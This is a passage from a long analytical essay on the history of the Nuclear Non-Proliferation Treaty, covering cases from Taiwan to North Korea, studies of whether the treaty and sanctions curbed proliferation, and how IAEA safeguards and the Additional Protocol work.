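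Taiwan ratified the NPT in 1970 but worked on weapons anyway. It had a Canadian research reactor similar to the one that made India's plutonium, and it tried to acquire the means to reprocess the fuel. In 1976 and 1977 the United States made it promise to stop reprocessing work and dismantle its reprocessing facilities. Some weapons research continued in secret. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States, and Washington had the reactor shut down.

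It is unclear why Taiwan took the risk when it depended so heavily on the United States. Julia Macdonald, a contributor to the Saunders roundtable, suggests that its leaders may have believed the American threats but expected to lose American protection whether or not they obeyed. They may also have thought they could keep the work hidden. A threat to withdraw protection has little force against a government that expects to lose it anyway, and by the early 1970s the United States was improving its relations with China.

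### Pakistan and Israel: when other interests came first

Pakistan decided to seek a bomb in 1972, after losing a war with India. In the late 1970s, Congress responded to India's test with laws requiring cuts in aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology under certain conditions. The United States cut off most aid to Pakistan in 1979. At the end of that year the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan as a route for arming the Afghan resistance. In the 2017 forum, Brands quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, who later said of the American objection to Pakistan's programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". The Reagan administration agreed a package of more than $3 billion in aid. By the time the United States cut off aid again, in 1990, the Soviet army had left Afghanistan and Pakistan could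 build a bomb.

The aid was partly meant to reduce Pakistan's need for nuclear weapons. Andrew Coe, another contributor to Saunders and colleagues, argues that it failed because Pakistan expected to receive it whether or not it stopped pursuing them. On this view, the failure is little evidence about whether rewards can work in general, because the aid was never really conditional.

Israel built its first bomb around 1967. The United States sold it F-4 fighter aircraft soon afterwards without requiring it to join the NPT. In 1969 Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached a private understanding: Israel would not test or announce its weapons, and the United States would stop pressing it to join. In research reviewed by the 2017 forum, Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller found that once the United States had failed to stop Pakistan and South Africa from developing nuclear weapons,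 it tried to persuade them too to keep their weapons hidden and untested. This made neighbours less likely to feel obliged to respond, but it also meant accepting the spread of nuclear weapons, which the treaty was supposed to prevent.

### South Africa, Argentina and Brazil: countries that changed course

South Africa had its own uranium and enriched it in a plant that no foreign inspector could enter. It had completed six bombs by 1989, when F. W. de Klerk became president and decided to give them up. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and the government was preparing to end apartheid and South Africa's international isolation. Some observers also suspect that it did not want to leave the bombs to a government led by the African National Congress. South Africa dismantled the bombs in secret, joined the NPT in July 1991 and admitted in 1993 that it had built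 them.

American sanctions from 1975 to 1982 failed to stop South Africa's programme, so it is hard to credit them with ending it. The NPT didn't make South Africa disarm either, but it gave a government that had already decided to do so a recognised way to prove it. The IAEA studied years of operating records to check that the plant's output matched the uranium South Africa had declared.

Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine faced a similar choice when the Soviet Union broke up and left nuclear weapons on their territory. All three sent the weapons to Russia and joined the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states in 1993 and 1994, in return for economic help and security assurances. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and 2022, and it is now much harder to persuade another country to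 accept a similar one.

Argentina had dismissed the NPT as "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*. Both Argentina and Brazil had secretly developed uranium enrichment under military rule while watching each other. Elected civilians took office in Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, and the two presidents began inviting each other to formerly secret sites. In 1991 the countries set up a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Another agreement that year brought in the IAEA. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

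ABACC addressed Argentina and Brazil's main objection to the treaty, its one-sided inspections. The two rivals accepted the same rules, and each learned directly what the other was doing. By the time they joined the NPT, membership required little that they weren't already doing.

But mutual inspection came after relations had begun to improve. Argentina and Brazil had not fought each other since the 1850s, and their new governments wanted trade and foreign credit. Both fit the political scientist Etel Solingen's argument that a country's integration into the world economy has a decisive effect on whether it seeks the bomb. India and Pakistan, which fought wars in 1965 and 1971, would have found mutual inspection much harder to start.

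### The 1992 accessions and the permanent treaty of 1995

France and China had the easiest route into the treaty because both had tested before its cut-off date and could keep their weapons. France had said in 1968 that it would behave as if it were a party. China had long denounced the treaty as discriminatory, and American officials believed China had helped Pakistan with a bomb design. When both joined in 1992, they took on a legal duty not to help other countries get nuclear weapons, which was useful because both could export whole reactors and plants.

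By then the Cold War was over. *A subtle call to greatness*, a study of the diplomacy leading up to 1995, explains that while there were two superpowers, a country outside the treaty that was under pressure from one could look to the other for help. Once the United States had no rival of similar strength, it had both more reason and more power to pursue non-proliferation.

The treaty's parties met in New York in April and May 1995 to decide how long to extend it. The Clinton administration had made extension a major goal, as American Affairs notes, and campaigned to make the treaty permanent. Several non-aligned countries preferred a series of fixed periods, because each renewal would give them a chance to ask what the nuclear-weapon states had done about disarmament. Canada collected signatures from more than 100 parties in favour of permanent extension. Once it was clear that a majority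 supported this, the conference extended the treaty permanently on 11 May without a vote.

In return, the parties promised the countries without nuclear weapons that they would hold stronger reviews every five years, complete a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996 and pursue disarmament principles that South Africa had helped to draft. A separate resolution called for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, which Egypt and other Arab states wanted because of Israel.

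Most of these promises have had disappointing results. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East still has no such zone. The 2026 review conference ended without an agreed document, partly because of a dispute over Iran, according to BASIC, a British research group on nuclear policy. If the treaty had been extended for fixed terms, dissatisfied countries could have threatened to let it lapse. Since 1995 they have only been able to threaten to leave, and by leaving they would lose the assurance that their neighbours remain bound. Permanence removed the risk of a failed renewal, but it also reduced the bargaining power of countries that had accepted the ban on condition that others disarm.

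### India's waiver of 2008

India, Israel and Pakistan remained outside the treaty. India tested several bombs in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. India was short of uranium, and the supplier rule of 1992 had made it difficult to buy foreign reactors and fuel because India would not put its weapons plants under inspection.

In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to reopen civilian nuclear trade. India would separate its civilian plants from its military ones, place 14 of its 22 power reactors under permanent IAEA safeguards, tighten its export controls and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. The other eight reactors, and the plants that made its bomb material, would stay closed to inspectors. On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which works by consensus, exempted India from its rule requiring safeguards on all of a country's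 nuclear facilities. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to agree.

Critics saw India's waiver as a reward for staying out of the treaty. Countries such as South Africa and Argentina had accepted full inspection partly to get nuclear trade, while India got that trade and kept its bombs. Foreign fuel for its civilian reactors could also free its scarce domestic uranium for weapons. The exception made the general rule harder to defend, because the rule's application now depended on which country was asking. Pakistan soon demanded similar treatment, and China later sold it more reactors, making the disputed claim that an older agreement covered them.

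Supporters saw the waiver as partial inclusion. India was not going to disarm after 34 years of sanctions and refusals, so they saw little sense in treating it forever as if it might. The treaty did not let India join while keeping its weapons, but the waiver put more of its reactors under inspection and gave it export obligations that it could lose trade by breaking. India had also not run a black market in centrifuges, as Pakistan's Khan had.

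Both readings are partly right. The waiver probably brought India's conduct closer to the treaty's rules. But it also suggested to countries deciding whether to join some future ban that a large and useful outsider might eventually get most of the benefits of membership on better terms than the members. The damage depends on how many countries could expect similar treatment, and few have India's size, market or value to Washington as a counterweight to China. The suppliers have not given India everything either. When India applied to join their group in 2016, China objected that it was not a party to the NPT.

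### Did the treaty itself make the difference?

More than 30 countries have explored acquiring nuclear weapons, but only four now have them besides the five that the NPT recognises, according to *Durable institution under fire*. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, adds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. This record is impressive, but it doesn't show that the treaty was the cause.

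Suppose 100 countries consider joining a treaty that bans building the bomb. Ninety don't want the bomb, and they join. The other ten want it and stay out, and four of them succeed in building it. No member has built a bomb, compared with 40 percent of outsiders, yet the treaty has changed nobody's behaviour. This is the selection problem, which arises because countries choose whether to join, and those that do may never have wanted what the treaty forbids.

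CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* points out that members' motives can differ greatly. Some never wanted a bomb and joined for the technology or the reputation. Others wanted one and joined reluctantly because allies pressed them. In others, a later government may have regretted the promise but feared the attention that expelling inspectors would draw. The treaty restrains only the last two groups, but all three have good reason to claim they belong to the first.

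Official statements are poor evidence of a country's nuclear intentions. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, quote Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." At the time, his navy was secretly developing centrifuges. Their official purpose was to make fuel for submarines, but they could also have made material for a bomb.

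CSIS reports that 13 quantitative studies had examined the link between NPT membership and proliferation. Six found that members were less likely to proliferate, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The disagreement isn't surprising, because so few countries have sought nuclear weapons that reclassifying one or two secret programmes can change a study's result.

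Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with the selection problem in 2016. They treated each country in each year as a separate case, such as Argentina in 1980, and used the country's observable characteristics to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the treaty by then. They then matched members with non-members that had a similar estimated likelihood. If two countries had seemed equally likely to join, a difference in their later behaviour would be better evidence of the treaty's effect than a comparison of all members with all outsiders.

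They estimated that a country outside the treaty had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, nearly six times the 1.14 percent chance for a member. They also found that members were less likely to succeed in getting a bomb.

Matching can only account for factors that researchers can observe, though, and a government that wants nuclear weapons has good reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden factor like this would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of their result. This makes it fairly likely that the treaty had some effect. The sixfold difference is less certain, because a weaker hidden factor could still account for part of it.

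It is also hard to decide what counts as the treaty's effect. South Korea ratified in 1975 under heavy American pressure and gave up its reprocessing plant the following year. In a statistical model, giving up the plant may appear as an effect of the treaty, even though Washington demanded both steps.

### The threat of sanctions

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) gives more credit to American pressure. He argues that after Congress made sanctions largely automatic in the late 1970s, countries that depended on the United States for trade, aid or defence became less likely to start weapons programmes. He uses global data from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions over nuclear programmes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

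Governments that would suffer most from sanctions don't start a nuclear weapons programme, so the United States ends up imposing sanctions mainly on governments that have already decided to accept them. Counting only those cases makes sanctions look less effective than they are. In his later book *Stopping the Bomb*, Miller found that sanctions ended an existing programme in only 3 of 22 cases, about 14 percent. Fuhrmann, reviewing the book in the roundtable, compares this to judging speed limits by the drivers who get tickets, which leaves out those who slow down because they fear a fine.

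Miller can also explain the exceptions. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before Congress passed its laws, so they underestimated the risk of punishment. They gave way when the threat became clear. Sanctions can also work if they are much more painful than a government expected, for instance because many countries join in.

The argument is hard to test because suppliers tightened their rules in the same years that Congress passed its laws, and the NPT was gaining members quickly. Miller accounted for each country's NPT membership and found a similar pattern. Fuhrmann replies that the treaty may also have affected countries that had not joined, by setting norms that made sanctions easier to justify. A comparison of years before and after 1976 could credit American law with some of the treaty's effect.

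Sarkar raises a different objection, that American policy was much less consistent than American law. The Carter administration waived its own new rules to keep sending reactor fuel to India. It also kept quiet in 1979 about a suspected nuclear test in the Indian Ocean, possibly by South Africa with Israeli help. If governments could see that useful friends escaped punishment, the threat should have deterred them less. This seriously weakens any claim that the United States enforced the rule on everyone. It weakens Miller's narrower finding about dependent countries less, because most of them could not count on an event like the invasion of Afghanistan to make them indispensable.

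### A bargain enforced by two rivals

Miller's account leaves out the Soviet Union. Coe and Vaynman (2015) give it a central role in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, which uses a game-theoretic model, archival documents and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join the NPT or broke it.

They argue that each superpower was better off stopping its own allies from getting the bomb, provided that the other did the same. An American president might have welcomed a nuclear-armed West Germany as a stronger ally against Moscow, but the Soviet Union would then have had less reason to restrain its own allies. Both sides would have ended up with more nuclear-armed allies and less influence over them, without gaining much on each other. The United States had already learned from France, and the Soviet Union from China, that allies with nuclear weapons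 are harder to influence.

Coe and Vaynman argue that voluntary compliance and joint enforcement by the superpowers depended on each other. Enforcement would have been too difficult if dozens of countries had resisted, but most preferred a world with few nuclear powers and complied voluntarily, as long as they could expect the superpowers to stop the few that did not. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation.

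In August 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, even though the two were competing for influence in southern Africa. American satellites confirmed the report, and Western governments pressed South Africa until it abandoned the site. South Africa still built nuclear weapons, but it never openly tested one.

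Leopoldo Nuti, a historian who contributed to the forum by Maddux and Macdonald, doubts that trouble with France and China explains the change in superpower policy. He thinks Moscow worried mainly about West Germany. He also argues that Washington changed course once Soviet missiles could reach the United States, because both sides then wanted to stabilise Europe and avoid war. If so, cooperation against proliferation was part of a wider effort to make the superpowers' rivalry safer, and it might not have happened without the fear of mutual destruction.

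On either explanation, two hostile governments enforced a ban together because each saw that it would be worse off without one. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published in January 2026, warns that growing competition between the United States, China and Russia is eroding that cooperation. Bell et al. (2023) argue that the sources of American leverage are declining too, so Washington will have to offer more for each non-proliferation deal.

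## 1971 to 1997: inspections, and what Iraq's secret programme changed

Sanctions and threats to withdraw protection only work if somebody notices when a country cheats. Among NPT members, detecting this was mainly the job of the IAEA's inspectors. In 1971 the agency's governing board approved a model for the safeguards agreements that Article III of the treaty requires. The text appears in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The stated aim of the safeguards is to detect in time any diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material from peaceful use, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection.

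### How inspectors account for uranium and plutonium

The system works much like a financial audit. When its agreement takes effect, a state has about a month to send the IAEA a list of all the nuclear material it must place under safeguards. It also supplies the design of each nuclear plant. The agency uses the list to open an inventory for the whole country, and inspectors can visit the places on the list to check that it is correct.

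The agency then divides each plant into "material balance areas", zones in which the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves. The operator records every delivery, shipment and loss, and the state reports the changes to the IAEA, normally within a month. Twice a year the agency tells the state how much material should be in each area according to the agency's records.

The operator also periodically measures the material on site. Suppose a fuel factory starts with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 500 and ships 480. It should have 1,020 kilograms left, but the operator measures only 1,017. The missing 3 kilograms are called "material unaccounted for". They may not have been stolen, because uranium sticks to the inside of pipes and every scale has some error. Inspectors have to judge whether the gap is larger than such causes can explain.

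Inspectors compare the plant's own records with the state's reports, make independent measurements and collect samples for laboratory analysis. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* describes cameras over used reactor fuel and seals on reactor components. An intact seal on a container gives inspectors good reason to think the contents have not changed since they last measured them. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, mentions proposals to monitor advanced AI chips much as the agency monitors uranium.

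The governments that negotiated the model agreement also wanted to limit what inspectors could see. West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would expose commercial secrets and burden their nuclear industries, while companies in the nuclear-weapon states faced neither problem. Under the agreement, IAEA inspectors on routine visits may enter only "strategic points" agreed in advance. They usually give a day to a week of notice, although they can make some visits unannounced. A state may reject individual inspectors, and the agreement caps routine inspection of a reactor at 50 inspector-days a year.

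The full safeguards procedures don't cover uranium in mines and ore-processing plants. A state may also withdraw material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine fuel, once it has made an arrangement with the agency.

### How much material matters, and how quickly

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It also estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb.

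| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days if already metal; 1–3 weeks if a pure compound; 1–3 months if in used fuel |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Same as for plutonium |
| Uranium below 20%, including natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

For enriched uranium, the figures refer to the uranium-235 in the material and not to its total weight. Take Iran's stockpile, which inspectors have been unable to verify since June 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reports an agency estimate of 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent. If all of it was at 60 percent:

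440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

265 kg ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

The same weight of reactor fuel enriched to 4 percent would contain about 18 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a quarter of one significant quantity.

Conversion times determine how often inspectors need to check. The agency's rule, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, is that the time available for detection should roughly match the conversion time. The agency therefore traditionally aimed to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that had not been in a reactor, within three months for the same materials in used fuel, and within a year for natural and low-enriched uranium.

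### Iraq's undeclared plants

In 1989 the IAEA said its inspections were mainly meant to confirm that a facility's records were correct. Such inspections could miss a country that kept accurate records at every plant it had declared while enriching unreported uranium somewhere else.

The model agreement addresses this possibility by giving the agency the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards cover *all* nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. If the agency thinks a state's information is inadequate, it can ask for a "special inspection" at other locations, but the state has to agree to the access. If the state refuses, the dispute can go to arbitration, or the agency's board can demand action if it considers the matter urgent. Before 1991 the agency had not used special inspections to search for undeclared plants, and it had little information about where to look.

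Iraq had ratified the NPT in 1969. Inspectors went about twice a year to Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found the declared material in order. After Israel bombed a French-built reactor there in 1981, Iraq put much more effort into enriching uranium secretly. Its main method used calutrons, machines that separate uranium-235 by bending a beam of charged uranium atoms with large magnets. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb but later gave them up because they used so much electricity. Iraq installed calutrons at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, began a second plant at Ash Sharqat and also worked on centrifuges. It did some of the secret work at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors did not visit.

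The reporting rules allowed a state to build most of an enrichment plant without telling anyone. Under the 1971 model agreement, states had to provide the design of a new plant as early as possible before nuclear material arrived, and the usual deadline was 180 days before. Iraq went further and broke its agreement by processing undeclared uranium.

Iraq also planned to use material that inspectors were already counting. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its research-reactor fuel, aiming to have one bomb by April 1991. The air war that started in January ended the programme.

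Inspectors discovered the full programme only because Iraq lost the war. The Security Council's ceasefire terms of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons programme and let inspectors go wherever they needed to. An Iraqi defector told American officials about the calutrons. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. In September, inspectors found documents on bomb design, and Iraqi officials held them in a car park for four days to stop them leaving with the papers. Inspectors on ordinary inspections did not have that access or the threat of renewed war behind them.

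Safeguards had made a secret programme harder for Iraq. The risk of detection at declared plants was one reason it built a separate, secret industry, using an inefficient method, and by 1991 it still had not enriched enough uranium for a bomb. But an agency that promises timely detection can't rely on a cheat being slow, and the system gave inspectors little chance of finding a secret programme.

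### The Additional Protocol of 1997

The IAEA concluded from the cases of Iraq and North Korea that effective verification also required looking for undeclared material and activities. In 1993 it began a reform called Programme 93+2, named for the year it started and the two years the agency hoped it would take. The IAEA says it separated the measures it could take under existing agreements from those that needed new legal authority from states. Under existing agreements, for instance, it could begin taking environmental samples at places its inspectors already visited. For the measures that needed new authority, the agency's board approved a Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540) in May 1997.

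A state that brings the protocol into force must declare much more than its nuclear material. It must describe every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, its research on enrichment and reprocessing even when this involves no nuclear material, its production of centrifuge parts and its exports of specialised equipment. A secret enrichment plant needs uranium, machines and trained staff, and evidence of each may appear in the declarations of the state or its suppliers. The agency can compare the declarations with satellite images, scientific papers and information from other governments.

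The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access" to more places. They can go anywhere on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can ask to take samples at locations the state never declared. If the state cannot provide access to one of these, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the agency's questions in another way, perhaps by allowing samples nearby. The state can also shield commercial or military secrets during a visit. These powers are much weaker than those inspectors had in Iraq after the war.

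Environmental sampling is useful because nuclear work produces dust that is very hard to clean up completely. Inspectors wipe walls, floors or equipment with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the uranium and plutonium in the microscopic particles the cloths pick up. If a state has declared that a plant enriches uranium to 4 percent and the dust contains particles at 60 percent, the state has to explain the difference. There may be an innocent explanation, because second-hand equipment can carry particles from another country. Inspectors still have to know roughly where to take the sample. Sampling air, soil or water across a large area to search for unknown plants would need separate approval from the board.

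Because one undeclared plant can make a declared inventory misleading, the agency now analyses each country as a whole. It works out the technically plausible ways the country could obtain one significant quantity, such as diverting used fuel and reprocessing it in a hidden plant, and estimates how long each would take. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts two years or less as "near term" and five years or more as "long term". The agency carries out more inspections for short routes and those involving the most sensitive material. For a hidden plant, where there is no inventory to check, it relies on complementary access and analysis at headquarters.

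The protocol had to be voluntary. Existing safeguards agreements can change only if both the state and the agency consent, and the NPT does not mention the protocol, which its drafters had not foreseen. Amending the treaty to require one would not have helped much, because an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Some countries also felt they had already accepted enough under an unequal treaty. Brazil wanted to protect its centrifuge designs, and Egypt objected to taking on new duties while Israel stayed outside the NPT.

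By 30 June 2025 the protocol was in force for 144 states, 138 of which had comprehensive agreements covering all their peaceful nuclear material. Another 47 states had safeguards agreements but no protocol in force. Membership is wide, but as with the NPT, a government planning a secret plant has the strongest reason to stay out. Suppliers can put some pressure on countries outside the protocol. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made the protocol a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology, with an exception that suited Argentina and Brazil because they already inspected each other.

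Without the protocol, the agency can normally conclude only that a state's *declared* material remains in peaceful use. With it, the agency may be able to conclude this about all the state's material, but not automatically. In 2024 the IAEA reached this broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol. For 61 others, its conclusion covered only declared material, usually because it had not finished its evaluation.

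The agency knows even less about some countries with very small nuclear programmes. An old form of agreement excuses them from sending an initial report and suspends most inspections. After 2005 the IAEA asked these states to accept a revised version, but 13 still had the old one in mid-2025, and the agency no longer draws any conclusion about those 13. Most of them probably have nothing to hide, but Iraq had shown the danger of assuming that a country with little declared material has little to inspect.

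### Are the quantities too large and the warnings too late?

Critics have long argued that a bomb needs less material than the agency's figures imply. The plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms, and the US government has since said that 4 kilograms can be enough. In the 1990s, analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed cutting the significant quantities to about an eighth of their current values.

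The figures matter because inspectors can't measure everything. They check enough items to have a good chance of noticing the loss of one significant quantity. If a bomb needs only half that amount, a state could take enough to build one with a lower risk of being caught.

The IAEA replies that its figures should be higher than the amount in a finished bomb because they include the material a state would unavoidably lose while converting it and shaping the parts. This is a reasonable defence of using 8 kilograms for a design that needs 6, but it is less convincing for a skilled designer who needs only 4. Lower figures would be safer but would require more measurements and inspectors.

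At very large plants, even the existing figure is hard to meet through accounting alone. A reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1 percent would have an annual uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors can reduce the problem by balancing the accounts more often and by monitoring the plant with cameras and radiation detectors, but better accounting cannot remove it completely.

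The objection that inspections may come too late is stronger. The agency estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, while the traditional target allowed inspectors a month to detect that the metal was missing. A state that acted just after an inspection might finish the parts before the next one. Even if inspectors discovered the loss promptly, the matter would have to go through the agency's board and perhaps the Security Council before governments acted together.

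The agency's estimates assume an unusually well-prepared state, with its conversion plants built and tested and all the non-nuclear parts of the bomb ready. They also leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon, so most states would need longer. The rule quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* allows the agency to accept longer detection times where it has concluded that a country has no undeclared material or activities. That is sensible if the conclusion is right, but it might be wrong in the countries that matter most.

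More frequent inspections can't solve the whole problem. If a state already has plutonium metal and a hidden workshop, other governments have about a week to respond, even if a camera raises the alarm on the first day. Warning times of months are possible only if the state doesn't hold such material, and the NPT sets no limit on how much it may hold.

### What inspections cost

The IAEA reported a regular safeguards budget of €162 million for 2023, plus €28 million in extra contributions. That paid for a department of 848 people, responsible for nuclear material equivalent to 235,939 significant quantities at 1,367 facilities and other locations. The total is about €139,000 per location, or €800 per significant quantity.

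An IAEA publication using 2021 data puts the core group of inspectors at about 275, in a department that then had around 870 staff. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they and their colleagues spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, an average of roughly ten per location. Some locations need only an occasional visit, while large plants that handle plutonium need far more attention.

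The agency can run the system with so few people because states do most of the accounting and equipment does much of the monitoring. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals. It also bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, up from 1,768 in 2023. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) warns that this workload is growing as nuclear power expands, while the agency's budget remains tight.

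## 1993 to 2026: North Korea, Iran and the treaty's response to violation

When inspectors find that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, they report to the IAEA's director general, who passes the report to the agency's 35-country board. The board can find the country in "non-compliance" by a simple majority, and no member has a veto. It then calls on the country to remedy the breach and reports it to the UN Security Council. The board doesn't need proof of a bomb programme. Under the 1971 model agreement, it can also report a country to the Council if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", so a country can't avoid a report just by keeping inspectors out.

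The board's own penalties are small. It can cut off technical help and ask for the return of equipment the agency supplied. The Security Council can order every UN member to stop trading with the country, and it can authorise force, but a resolution needs nine of its fifteen votes and any permanent member can veto it. If the Council does nothing, the treaty provides no further step. Other governments can then impose their own sanctions, offer the violator a deal, attack it or live with the violation. Governments have done all four across the two cases of North Korea and Iran.

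### North Korea's undeclared plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992, years after the treaty's deadline. On 4 May it sent the IAEA its first report on its nuclear material, declaring about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it separated on a single occasion at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site. The agency analysed the plutonium and the waste left over from reprocessing, and the two did not match. Plutonium also changes slowly after it is separated, which gives a rough date for the separation, and the samples suggested several rounds of reprocessing. North Korea therefore probably had more plutonium than it had declared.

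North Korea refused to let inspectors visit two sites that seemed to store nuclear waste. Early in 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, using a power it had not invoked before, according to the International Peace Institute (2010). North Korea responded on 12 March by giving notice that it would leave the NPT. It cited an American and South Korean military exercise and complained that the inspectors lacked objectivity (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005).

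On 1 April the board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, but only "to invite" North Korea to meet its obligations, according to a United Nations history. On 11 June the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal, one day before it was due to take effect.

Within months of arriving, the inspectors had caught North Korea's secretive government in a false declaration. But North Korea still did not let them into the waste sites after the Council's invitation, and in 1994 it unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about its past output. The Clinton administration sought sanctions and drew up plans to bomb Yongbyon. A visit to North Korea by former president Jimmy Carter that June reopened talks.

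In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze its reactor and reprocessing plant, stop building two larger reactors and let the IAEA monitor the freeze. In return, the United States promised to arrange two modern power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The deal postponed the inspection that had started the crisis, into North Korea's past plutonium production, until a large part of the first new reactor was finished.

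Critics objected that North Korea was being rewarded for breaking the rules. The freeze held for eight years, though, and North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. During those years it secretly acquired centrifuge technology from Khan's network in Pakistan, and the freeze did not cover this second route to a bomb.

In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The United States and its partners stopped fuel oil shipments, and in December North Korea removed the agency's cameras and seals from Yongbyon and expelled its inspectors (The Asia Business Daily, *Today Marks 20 Years Since North Korea's NPT Withdrawal*). On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. In a statement quoted by PBS (2003), it denied any intention of making nuclear weapons and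 promised that "at this stage" its nuclear work would serve only peaceful purposes.

The board reported North Korea to the Council again in February 2003. China opposed any penalty, and the Council took no action. North Korea tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council unanimously imposed sanctions, thirteen and a half years after the board first found a breach.

### Whether North Korea ever left the treaty

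Article X requires three months' notice, but North Korea declared in January 2003 that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It argued that it had already used up all but one day of the notice period in 1993.

That argument depended on an ambiguity that both sides had tolerated for ten years. WISE International described the two readings soon after the 1993 suspension. Western lawyers thought North Korea remained a full member with all its duties. North Korea thought it had already withdrawn, and had suspended the effect of withdrawal only to talk to the United States. In a text published by the IAEA, North Korea claimed a "unique" status and quoted an American diplomat, Thomas Hubbard, as accepting the description in December 1993. The ambiguity helped keep talks and some inspections going, but it also gave North Korea its excuse for withdrawing on a day's notice.

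The excuse is weak because accepting it would undermine the purpose of the notice period, which George Bunn and John Rhinelander explain in *NPT Withdrawal* is to let the Security Council deal with a withdrawal that might threaten peace. The Council would lose that chance if a country could use up most of its notice and save the last day for later. But rejecting the excuse delays North Korea's withdrawal by only three months, because the January 2003 announcement can count as a fresh notice. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research group, says the generally held view is that the withdrawal took effect on 10 April 2003. VOA reported that Japan disagreed that month, saying North Korea was still bound because it had not followed the proper procedure.

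The treaty's members have never ruled on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. The Associated Press's count of 191 parties, in a report carried by WTOP in May 2026, includes North Korea. At treaty meetings after 2003, the chair kept the country's nameplate, neither displaying it nor declaring that North Korea had left. Governments probably found the vagueness useful, because accepting the withdrawal would have conceded that a violator could leave the treaty, and rejecting it would have left them with a nuclear-armed member they had no means of inspecting.

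Whether North Korea is still a party to the NPT matters most for inspections, because its safeguards agreement lasts only as long as it is a party, as the American Society of International Law's *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* points out. It matters less for sanctions. In 2006 the UN Security Council ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and retract its announcement of withdrawal, and that order rests on the UN Charter, which binds North Korea whether or not it belongs to the NPT.

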